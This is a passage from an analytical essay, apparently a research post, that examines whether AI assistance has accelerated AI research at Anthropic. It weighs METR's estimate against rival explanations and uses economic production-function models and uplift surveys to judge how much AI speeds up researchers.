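METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for the computation used in each stage of training, so it could judge this much better than anyone outside. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview from earlier in the year, could only cite Greenblatt's speculation that the model took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That would be roughly on trend for the industry, but the analysis left open whether it was above trend for Anthropic.

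METR found only that growth in training compute can't explain why progress was faster in the later period. Training runs kept growing, so more computation still accounts for part of the progress in both periods. The finding also doesn't cover experiment compute, the computation that researchers use to test ideas. Experiment compute could have grown faster and produced better methods without any help from AI.

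METR then guesses that a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, comes from AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR applies the 80% only to the present. It thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when the line first bends.

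Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for the 80% are redacted. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The public evidence is mixed. Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" for AI doing important training work alone, but METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. So if AI caused the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping people work faster, not by working independently.

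The interviews do not all support METR's guess. dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user, notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment pointed to hiring. One ranked it first among the causes of the speed-up, and the other placed it in the top two. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. These opinions are useful evidence because the researchers know which methods went into which models. Three of the eleven gave weight to something other than AI, which is a lot given the estimate of 80%.

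If AI assistance can double a company's pace, a rival with nearly equal models, such as OpenAI, should see a similar gain. Grendel1209 (2026), another LessWrong user, argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's published data on its own research count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor had grown about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

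The comparison is weaker than it looks because the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality. A researcher who uses AI to choose better experiments could make faster progress while running the same number. Chips also limit how many experiments a company can run, however quickly its staff write the code. But the OpenAI data show that measures of activity can grow much faster than measures closer to research output.

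### The reasoning-model explanation

The most interesting objection comes from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who breaks the public index down by company in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The index's slope doubled in 2024, after reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year. Their break came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with the slope suddenly changing to about twice its old value and a roughly straight line on either side.

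On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, when it began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this first and led the industry for a while. Anthropic did it later and is now improving faster than OpenAI, because it was already improving slightly faster before the change. The industry's best score has not sped up a second time, as it would have if AI assistance had doubled the pace again. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were then too weak to have caused it.

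If the rest of the industry had already sped up in 2024, that would explain why METR's estimate of the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it added other developers' models, a question METR left open. The added models would make the period before October 2025 look faster, which would lower the ratio.

METR's finding about the growth of training computation doesn't rule it out either. A company can move computation from the main training stage to reinforcement learning without its total computation growing any faster. METR saw figures for each stage, but it didn't say in its public statement whether the balance between them changed.

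The argument's weak point is timing, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The argument therefore requires the cause to be a later increase in the scale or quality of reinforcement learning, and outsiders don't know when that happened. The explanation also does little to account for why the fast rate has lasted. METR accepts that something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but claims that AI has since become the main cause. Two causes acting one after the other could produce a single straight line.

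If a new training method raised the rate once, as in nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic's line should stay straight at about 29 points a year, or flatten as the easy gains run out. If growing AI assistance is raising the rate, as in METR's account, the line should bend upwards. So far it is straight, which fits nostalgebraist's account slightly better. It would also fit METR's account if ideas are getting harder to find at about the same rate as AI is improving.

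### A jump or a new slope

Mythos Preview is so far above the models around it that an analyst's conclusions depend heavily on how they treat it. The results for Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump in capability when Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Mowshowitz grants that this reading was once valid, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out because they continue the steeper trend.

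In dprkay's redrawn versions of METR's chart, two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and their scores differ from those of the public models by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. Each is probably a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart, so the two add less information than extra dots on a chart suggest.

dprkay then tried allowing both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. This fitted the data well, with a slope after Mythos 1.63 times the slope before it. Placing the change ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to start benefiting from it, gave 1.69. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, and dprkay agrees with that, but the mixture is harder to dismiss.

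A rough calculation from the published figures gives a similar answer. Six months of progress in two months put Mythos Preview about four months ahead of schedule, which is 4.5 points on a line rising 13.6 points a year. At METR's steeper rate, Anthropic gained about 29 points in the year after October 2025. Subtracting 4.5 for a one-off jump leaves 24.5, or 1.6 times the earlier 15. On this reading, roughly a third of the apparent acceleration came from a single step up to a larger kind of model, and the rest came from a faster rate.

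The Opus models alone have recently gained almost 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the higher Mythos line. These rates can't both last, or the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training Opus on the outputs of Mythos, a form of distillation. The Opus gains would then be partly catch-up progress, and a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's best methods are improving. But the most recent Opus model is close to the Mythos line, so distillation probably explains only part of the Opus gains.

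A jump would not conflict with METR's finding about training computation. dprkay reads the finding as a claim about the slope, that the computation used for Anthropic's training runs did not start doubling faster. Mythos Preview could have been on the long-run trend for computation while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. The gap between Mythos and its contemporaries would then come mostly from the size of the training run, and the slope across all the models would have to come from something else.

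A model can only speed up the research that follows it. It first has to spread through the company, researchers have to learn to use it, and the methods they find have to go into another training run. dprkay guesses that improvements to the main training stage take three to six months to show up in a finished model. If that is right, Mythos can't have caused gains in spring 2026, and AI assistance could explain them only if an earlier model, such as Opus 4.5, had already begun to help. dprkay concludes that the rate is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

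### Saturated benchmarks and a slow baseline

METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with its models answering nearly everything correctly. Because the index uses an S-shaped curve, going from 97% to 99% on a test counts for about as much added capability as going from 50% to 75%. A few ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys can then move a model's score as much as a real improvement would. As more tests become saturated, the index also depends more on the few hard ones that remain. If Anthropic has trained heavily for the skills in those, the index will rise faster than general ability.

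Saturation can also make 1.9 an underestimate of the acceleration, because the index understates the newest models' improvement if the hardest tests are too easy for them. METR can't say which effect is stronger, so saturation makes the estimate more uncertain without showing whether it is too high or too low. dprkay raises a related worry that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark designers respond to new models by writing harder tests, and developers respond to new tests by training for them.

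METR also lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, since dividing the recent slope by a smaller historical one gives a larger ratio. The reference period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and figures Anthropic published later suggest that the company was improving its models in only one way for part of that time.

The figures are for three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, released between June 2024 and February 2025. All three had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the main stage of training. The Japanese technology site oaoage reports in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) that their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. That is a gain of 10 points in eight months, or 15 points a year, which matches Anthropic's earlier trend, and almost all of it came from later stages of training. If Anthropic has since gone back to improving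 pretraining as well, the extra progress would look like an acceleration compared with those months, even though companies had improved both stages together before.

However, the record on the public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Anthropic's reference rate of 15 points a year was about average for the leading companies. That rate may still be slow compared with what Anthropic could have done.

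### Pretraining loss as a second measure

Loss offers a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Perplexity is another form of loss, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the results for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

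A sevenfold break is much larger than anything in the capability indices, but it may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its main training runs, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. Spud's date matches the bend. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, and a backlog released all at once would produce a period of steep progress without help from AI.

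The public capability index doesn't show a matching break. METR's staff suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The suggestion comes from a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual work. If they are right, better prediction of text would not translate evenly into better benchmark scores.

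Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its main training stage, but that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Loss falls over time on both companies' charts. Each company measures loss with its own code, so the slopes can be compared but the levels can't.

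Anthropic's curve is a poor test of the break in late 2025, whatever its slope, because loss and capability can move separately. The Sonnet models show one kind of separation, with AECI rising while loss stands still. OpenAI's models show another:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

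o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI with almost the same loss. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A break in AECI caused by better reinforcement learning would not appear in the loss curve. A break in loss could also take months to appear in AECI, because a company must first put the improved model through the later stages of training.

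Mythos is a recent example. One commenter on Lifland's post thinks Anthropic's curve confirms that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, released two months apart, came from the same main training run. If so, any gain between them came after that run.

Kaplan adds that developers can move the loss figure by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. A company could therefore produce an apparent break, or hide one, without its models becoming any better or worse at useful work.

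### From a capability slope to algorithmic efficiency

Estimating the rate of software progress from a capability trend requires subtracting the part due to computation, as Epoch AI does for the public index. METR had the data to do this for Anthropic, but the algorithmic progress estimates are redacted, so outsiders can only apply the industry-wide figures to Anthropic.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found capability rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with about 0.25 of that coming from training computation, which grew about 4.5x a year. If capability rose 1.9 times as fast while computation kept growing at that pace, all of the additional progress would have to come from better methods, and their yearly contribution would be about 2.7 times as large. Cotra uses the same reasoning, starting from a doubling, and reaches a similar range of 2.5x to 3x.

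Expressed as a yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability, the result is far more sensitive. It depends on k, the amount of capability that extra computation adds. The table uses Ho, Denain and colleagues' average for Meta's model families and their higher figure for all models:

| Capability slope ratio | Yearly efficiency gain if k = 0.168 | Yearly efficiency gain if k = 0.22 |
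|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (old rate) | 6x | 2.7x |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 22x | 7x |
| 1.9 (METR's AECI estimate) | 110x | 26x |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 2,100x | 240x |

A gain of 110x a year would mean that the computation needed for a given capability halves about every eight weeks. That is very hard to believe of training algorithms, and the most likely error is in the conversion. Both values of k come from models that mostly predate heavy reinforcement learning. If a unit of computation now produces more capability than it did for those models, more of the recent progress comes from computation, and less from methods, than the 110x figure implies.

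As with the public index, better training data, extra computation when models answer, and training aimed at the benchmarks would all raise the AECI slope. The AECI chart is therefore consistent with the efficiency trend inside Anthropic having steepened by a factor of two or three, or by much less.

The slope can support a weaker claim. If METR is right that training computation did not start growing faster, then something other than larger training runs sped up Anthropic's progress, and the main candidate is better methods in the broad sense, including data. Finding those methods also takes computation, so Cotra argues that if AI did cause the doubling, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by considerably more than a factor of two.

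## Adjusting for more researchers and more experiment compute

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubled pace of progress counts as dramatic acceleration only if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra explains that a doubling caused by faster growth in computation or other inputs would not qualify. Any rate of software progress needs the same check, because hiring more researchers and adding chips for experiments can raise it without any help from AI.

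A steady rate of software progress can also mislead, because AI may be helping to sustain it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014, when research inputs grew 5.15% a year and productivity only 1.41%. One interpretation is that each gain took more research than the last. If an AI company's software progress holds steady while its staff and chips multiply, ideas may be getting harder to find, and AI assistance may be helping to keep the rate from falling.

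### The research production function

The economist Chad Jones proposed a formula in 1995 that links research inputs to progress across a whole economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

growth rate of S = a × I^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in some starting year, and I is the amount of research inputs. The constant a converts inputs into progress. λ determines how much progress speeds up immediately when inputs increase. If λ is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the rate of progress. λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each gain in efficiency makes the next one take longer.

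Research inputs combine people and chips:

I = L^α × K^(1−α)

L is the number of researchers, K is experiment compute, and α is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. With α at 0.5, doubling both L and K doubles I, while doubling only one multiplies I by 1.41.

Suppose inputs grow at a constant yearly rate, g_I. In the steady state, efficiency also grows at a constant rate, g_S. The left side of Jones's formula is then fixed, so the rise in I^λ must exactly cancel the fall in S^(−β). I^λ grows at λ × g_I, and S^β grows at β × g_S. Setting the two equal gives:

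g_S = (λ/β) × g_I = r × g_I

The ratio r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research inputs double. If r is 2 and those inputs double every year, efficiency quadruples every year.

Suppose a company's research staff grows 1.5x a year and its experiment compute grows 3x, with the two weighted equally. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4.

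| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (assumed) | 1.5x | 0.6 |
| Experiment compute (assumed) | 3x | 1.6 |
| Research inputs | 2.1x | 1.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.9x | 1.5 |

Without any contribution from AI, efficiency improves 2.9x a year, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models. If the company then raises more money and both inputs start doubling twice as often, efficiency will eventually improve 8.2x a year, a slope ratio of two. With these values, progress is about 1.5 times as fast as before after one year, and it takes nearly three years to reach 1.9 times. An outsider would see a gradual, lasting trend break and could easily attribute it to AI.

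By contrast, a single jump in inputs speeds up progress most at the start. If the company doubles its inputs overnight and then returns to its old growth rate, progress immediately runs 1.6 times as fast. The speedup shrinks to 1.3 times after a year and about 1.15 times after two, because the company has used up the easier ideas sooner.

### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of inputs is a quick way to estimate r, but it is only reliable near the steady state, so they also fitted versions of Jones's formula that allow for random variation.

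| Software | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in inputs | r by simple division | r by fitted model (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2.5x | 1.9x | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, practice needed | 2.1x | 1.6x | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1.4x | 1.09x | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1.12x | 1.08x | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
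| Stockfish, a chess program | 55% | 23% | 2.4 | 0.83 (about 0.6–1.1) |

The first four estimates each use one long-run figure for efficiency, so their ranges depend partly on the researchers' starting assumptions. Research input is counted as the number of people who published papers on the subject, which leaves out experiment compute. Leaving it out biases r upwards if compute grew faster than the number of authors. If the compute for image-recognition experiments had tripled every year and counted as much as labour, the simple estimate of 1.45 would drop to about 1.07.

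Stockfish has the best data, with about 255 measurements of playing strength and a daily count of test games run by its developers. Its efficiency grew 55% a year while test volume grew 23%, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4. The fitted r is only 0.83, which implies that efficiency growth should settle at about 19% a year. On this model, Stockfish was far from its steady state, and its progress would have slowed even as testing kept expanding. An AI company could be in the same position, so a high rate of software progress today need not mean a high r.

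The worked example for language models assumes that inputs grew 2.1x a year. Under that assumption, the 1.8x to 5.3x interval from the preprint by Ho and colleagues gives a rough range for r of 0.8 to 2.2. This range covers only the error in measuring efficiency, not the uncertainty in input growth.

Erdil and colleagues warn that choosing the inputs is often the larger problem. Someone studying chess programs could count the few people who work on leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the smaller group can grow much faster. Spending is no better a measure, because a rush of money into research can raise salaries without a proportional increase in research. Causation can also run backwards, since people put more effort into a field when it looks promising.

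In some of their data, the chosen inputs barely predicted progress. For the US economy, a test could not rule out that research inputs had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Inputs and productivity had risen together so closely that 67 years of data held about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent years. Data from fast-growing AI companies are likely to have the same problem. They might be enough to estimate r but not λ, which determines how strongly a sudden addition of AI labour would show up in the first year.

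### Counting researchers and chips

The best public attempt to assemble research inputs for AI companies is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which collects yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff, so a company that hired mostly salespeople would appear to have expanded its research.

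Experiment compute is harder still to estimate. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year, and they call experiment compute the coarsest of their variables. In their data, it therefore grows exactly as fast as training compute. If a company had shifted chips from training to experiments, their data would not show it.

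Other figures are also uncertain, including the growth of experiment compute. Kwa, a METR researcher, assumes in a July 2026 research note that it triples each year. He gives compute a weight of 0.45 in research, so the added compute alone multiplies effective research inputs by about 1.6 a year. If experiment compute grew as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 4.2x a year, the factor would be 1.9.

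Counting labour has also become harder because some of it is no longer human. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. These hours can't simply be added to the human ones, which would make labour seven times as large, because an agent hour and a researcher hour are not equivalent. The figure also covers the whole company, not just its researchers, and people still have to direct the agents and check their work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can contribute.

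### Whether labour can make up for scarce chips

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that more labour always helps, however few chips there are. Critics of the feedback loop think this is too generous, because researchers would have to wait for chips to test the extra ideas. However, researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, run them at smaller scale, and drop weak ideas before using any computation on them.

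A more general formula can represent both views:

I = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, labour and compute are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back the total. Above 1 they are substitutes. The table gives the rise in research inputs if labour grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights:

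| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |

The choice of σ makes little difference when labour doubles, but a very large one when it increases a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research inputs, so small changes in the past provide little evidence about what very large amounts of AI labour would do.

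Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Renting chips became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought much more compute per employee. In the simplest version of their analysis, each 1% change in relative prices was associated with a 2.58% change in the ratio of compute to staff, which gives a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, labour and compute substitute for each other easily.

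Whitfill and Wu's other version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models, since a test that was useful for GPT-2 may be too small to be useful for a current model. It therefore replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not replace it. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

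The second result depends heavily on the missing data. Since experiment compute is always a third of training compute in the dataset, the number of frontier-size experiments never changes. Controlling for training compute removes all the variation in experiment compute, so the estimate reflects little more than how headcount moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much. The simpler version has better data but ignores the fact that experiments grow with model size. Neither estimate settles the dispute, since both use just 27 observations from four companies.

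Researchers tend to describe chips as the limit on AI progress. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said his field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so a large increase in labour would not speed up progress enormously.

METR's finding at Anthropic counts against the strictest version of this view, if METR is right about the cause. If AI labour made software progress 2.5 times as fast while experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, then with equal weights σ must be at least 0.57. At a lower σ, even unlimited labour could not produce that speedup. The argument fails if Anthropic also had more chips for experiments than its earlier trend implied.

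### Working backwards from a doubled rate

Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas version to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall pace. She starts from how much faster software progress must be for the overall pace to double if training computation keeps growing at its old rate. The answer is 2.5 times if better methods used to provide two-thirds of the gains in capability, and 3 times if they provided half. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

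Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour (α = 0.5). Making software progress two to three times as fast would then take a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour.

These figures describe researchers working faster, which speeds up research more than increasing the number of researchers by the same factor. If everyone at a company thought, typed and held meetings ten times as fast, and its chips ran ten times as fast, it would finish a year's research in about five weeks. Hiring ten times as many people would speed it up less, because they would duplicate work and spend time coordinating. Cotra's calculation therefore leaves out λ, the penalty for working in parallel. She doubts that any amount of hiring would have let Anthropic match the effect.

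Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. With the values in the worked example, if software progress runs at 2.5 times its old pace, efficiency doubles 3.8 times a year instead of 1.5. Because β is 0.5, research effort must then double 1.9 times a year to keep that pace. Growth in staff and chips supplies about 0.8 of those doublings, so AI must supply the other 1.1. Since labour has only half the weight, the speed-up from AI must double about 2.3 times a year, or grow nearly fivefold. A company that needed a 6x speed-up at the start would need 10x about four months later and 30x after a year. Cotra's estimate for the present is about 10x, and she calls it very uncertain.

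The answer is very sensitive to the weight on labour. In spring 2026, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research used a similar model in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and two-thirds of progress coming from methods. Under those assumptions, doubling the overall rate of progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Redwood also considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change the required speed-up to 3.7x and 21x respectively.

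The starting figure matters as much. If it is 1.4, METR's slope ratio for models from all developers, the labour speed-up required in Redwood's model is only about 2.3x.

Experiment compute could also account for part of the gap, and METR's finding on training computation does not cover it. Suppose Anthropic had three times as much experiment compute as its old trend implied. By Redwood's weights, the extra compute alone would make research 1.6 times as fast, and the labour speed-up needed for a doubling would fall from 5.3x to about 2.2x. Without figures for experiment compute, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's researchers are working five times as fast, or twice as fast with much more compute.

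### Estimates of researcher uplift

Cotra notes that her 10x agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human research work. The table converts each estimate into overall progress using Redwood's weights, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

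| Source | Researcher uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, April | 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Kwa, July | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Anthropic staff survey, March | 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| Cotra, November | 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x |
| Informal staff reports, autumn | 12x | 3.9x | 2.9x |

Taken literally, the 12x figure would make Anthropic's overall progress nearly three times as fast as without AI, while METR measured about twice as fast. The gap could exist because new ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra suggests, or because staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

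Redwood made its estimate in response to the 4x survey result that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model. With low confidence, Redwood put the true speedup at about 1.55x for all of a researcher's work and about 1.75x for engineering alone. It complained that Anthropic had not explained what staff were asked. An employee who reported 4x might have meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a weaker claim than saying AI is as valuable as working four times as fast at everything, because without AI the employee would have chosen different tasks.

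Anthropic and Redwood also disagreed about how much uplift it would take to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated about 40x, roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood estimated about 5x, and understood that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give about 8x. A company that assumes 40x is needed could see very large productivity gains and still consider itself far from the threshold in its safety policy.

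### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa estimates the uplift from code output rather than opinions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps only with coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

Kwa found that this answer barely depends on whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes, because the estimate starts from an eightfold increase in code. If they are strong complements, researchers shift time to other work as coding gets faster, so each hour of coding must have become far more productive to yield eight times the code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller hourly gain is enough.

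| Elasticity between coding and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4. If it had grown by much more or much less, the assumed elasticity would matter more.

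The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa calculates that adjusting for a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, would reduce the uplift to around 2x. He also expects that people are using AI to produce things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. His estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x when he accounts for AI probably speeding up important code less than routine code. His central guess is 2.5x, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

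Kwa's figure leaves out help with reading, planning and analysis, so the true uplift could have been higher. The figure is also for the second quarter, and code output was rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. Even so, 10x is far above 2.5x. By the same formula, if AI helped only with code, a tenfold uplift would need a hundredfold rise in useful code.

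### Why self-reports run high

METR's early-2025 experiment also tested how well people judge their own speed. Open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, and Anthropic's staff are experienced, but the result shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) tried to reduce the problem in a survey of technical workers by asking separately about speed and value. Value means what the respondent's team or managers would find useful. Someone who builds a small dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day works much faster, but produces little value if nobody needed it.

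Anthropic's surveys have also been small. The 16 employees surveyed for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card estimated gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

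A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), gave every participant eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

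The comparison is between two AI models, but combining it with the survey gives a rough estimate of the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 gave its users a 2.5x gain, as the sixteen Anthropic employees surveyed believed, Fable 5 would give about 4.5x on a task like this one. For Fable 5 to give 12x, Opus 4.6 would have had to give nearly 7x. Anthropic's staff were describing internal models, which may be considerably stronger than Fable 5, so 12x is not impossible. But it would require a large further gain across all of a researcher's work, and optimising a script is a favourable case for AI because the result is easy to measure.

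Evidence from outside the company therefore suggests an uplift of perhaps 2x to 5x in mid-2026, and rising. Cotra's 10x is possible by autumn, but it depends on METR's full doubling, on AI being the cause, and on experiment compute staying close to its earlier trend.

### An adjusted rate of software progress

A better measure than the raw rate would subtract the progress that growing staff and chips should have produced anyway:

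adjusted rate = g_S − r × (α × g_L + (1−α) × g_K)

All growth rates are in doublings per year. g_S is the growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured at a constant training-run scale so that larger runs don't inflate it. g_L is the growth in human researchers, and g_K is the growth in experiment compute. Because g_L includes only people, the contribution of AI labour stays in the remainder, along with luck and any unusually productive new line of research.

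In the worked example, the adjusted rate is zero. Suppose the company's efficiency gain then rises from 2.9x to 5x a year, or from 1.5 to 2.3 doublings, making the raw rate about 50% faster. If the company has also begun to double its research staff and quadruple its experiment compute every year, its inputs double 1.5 times a year. With r at 1.4, those inputs account for 2.1 of the 2.3 doublings, so the adjusted rate is only 0.2 doublings a year. With r at 1.1, it is nearly 0.7. This adjustment subtracts too much in the first year or two after inputs speed up, because efficiency takes time to respond, so a company would do better to fit the full production function to quarterly data.

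Almost none of what this needs is public:

| Part | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency (g_S) | Wide estimates from public models; Anthropic redacted the internal ones that METR saw |
| Growth in human researchers (g_L) | Total headcount, without a split between research and other staff |
| Growth in experiment compute (g_K) | One reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024 |
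| Returns to research effort (r) | Estimates for other software, mostly between 0.8 and 1.6 with wide ranges |
| Weight on labour (α) and elasticity (σ) | Judgement, and two conflicting estimates of σ |

METR had more information at Anthropic, including employee surveys, as Lorica reports. Some of the other information may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computation. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Regular reports on the allocation of computation could supply the missing data on experiment compute. The three measurements don't include algorithmic efficiency, so outsiders would still have to estimate it before using the other figures to adjust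 it.

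## How large and how lasting a break must be

After a company subtracts the effect of extra staff and chips, some progress may be left over. If AI assistance is the cause, the company has to work out whether that assistance is building on itself in a feedback loop or has given research a one-time boost that will wear off. A closing feedback loop should produce a recognisable pattern in the rate of progress, but the pattern can take years to distinguish from noise.

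### When a loop sustains itself

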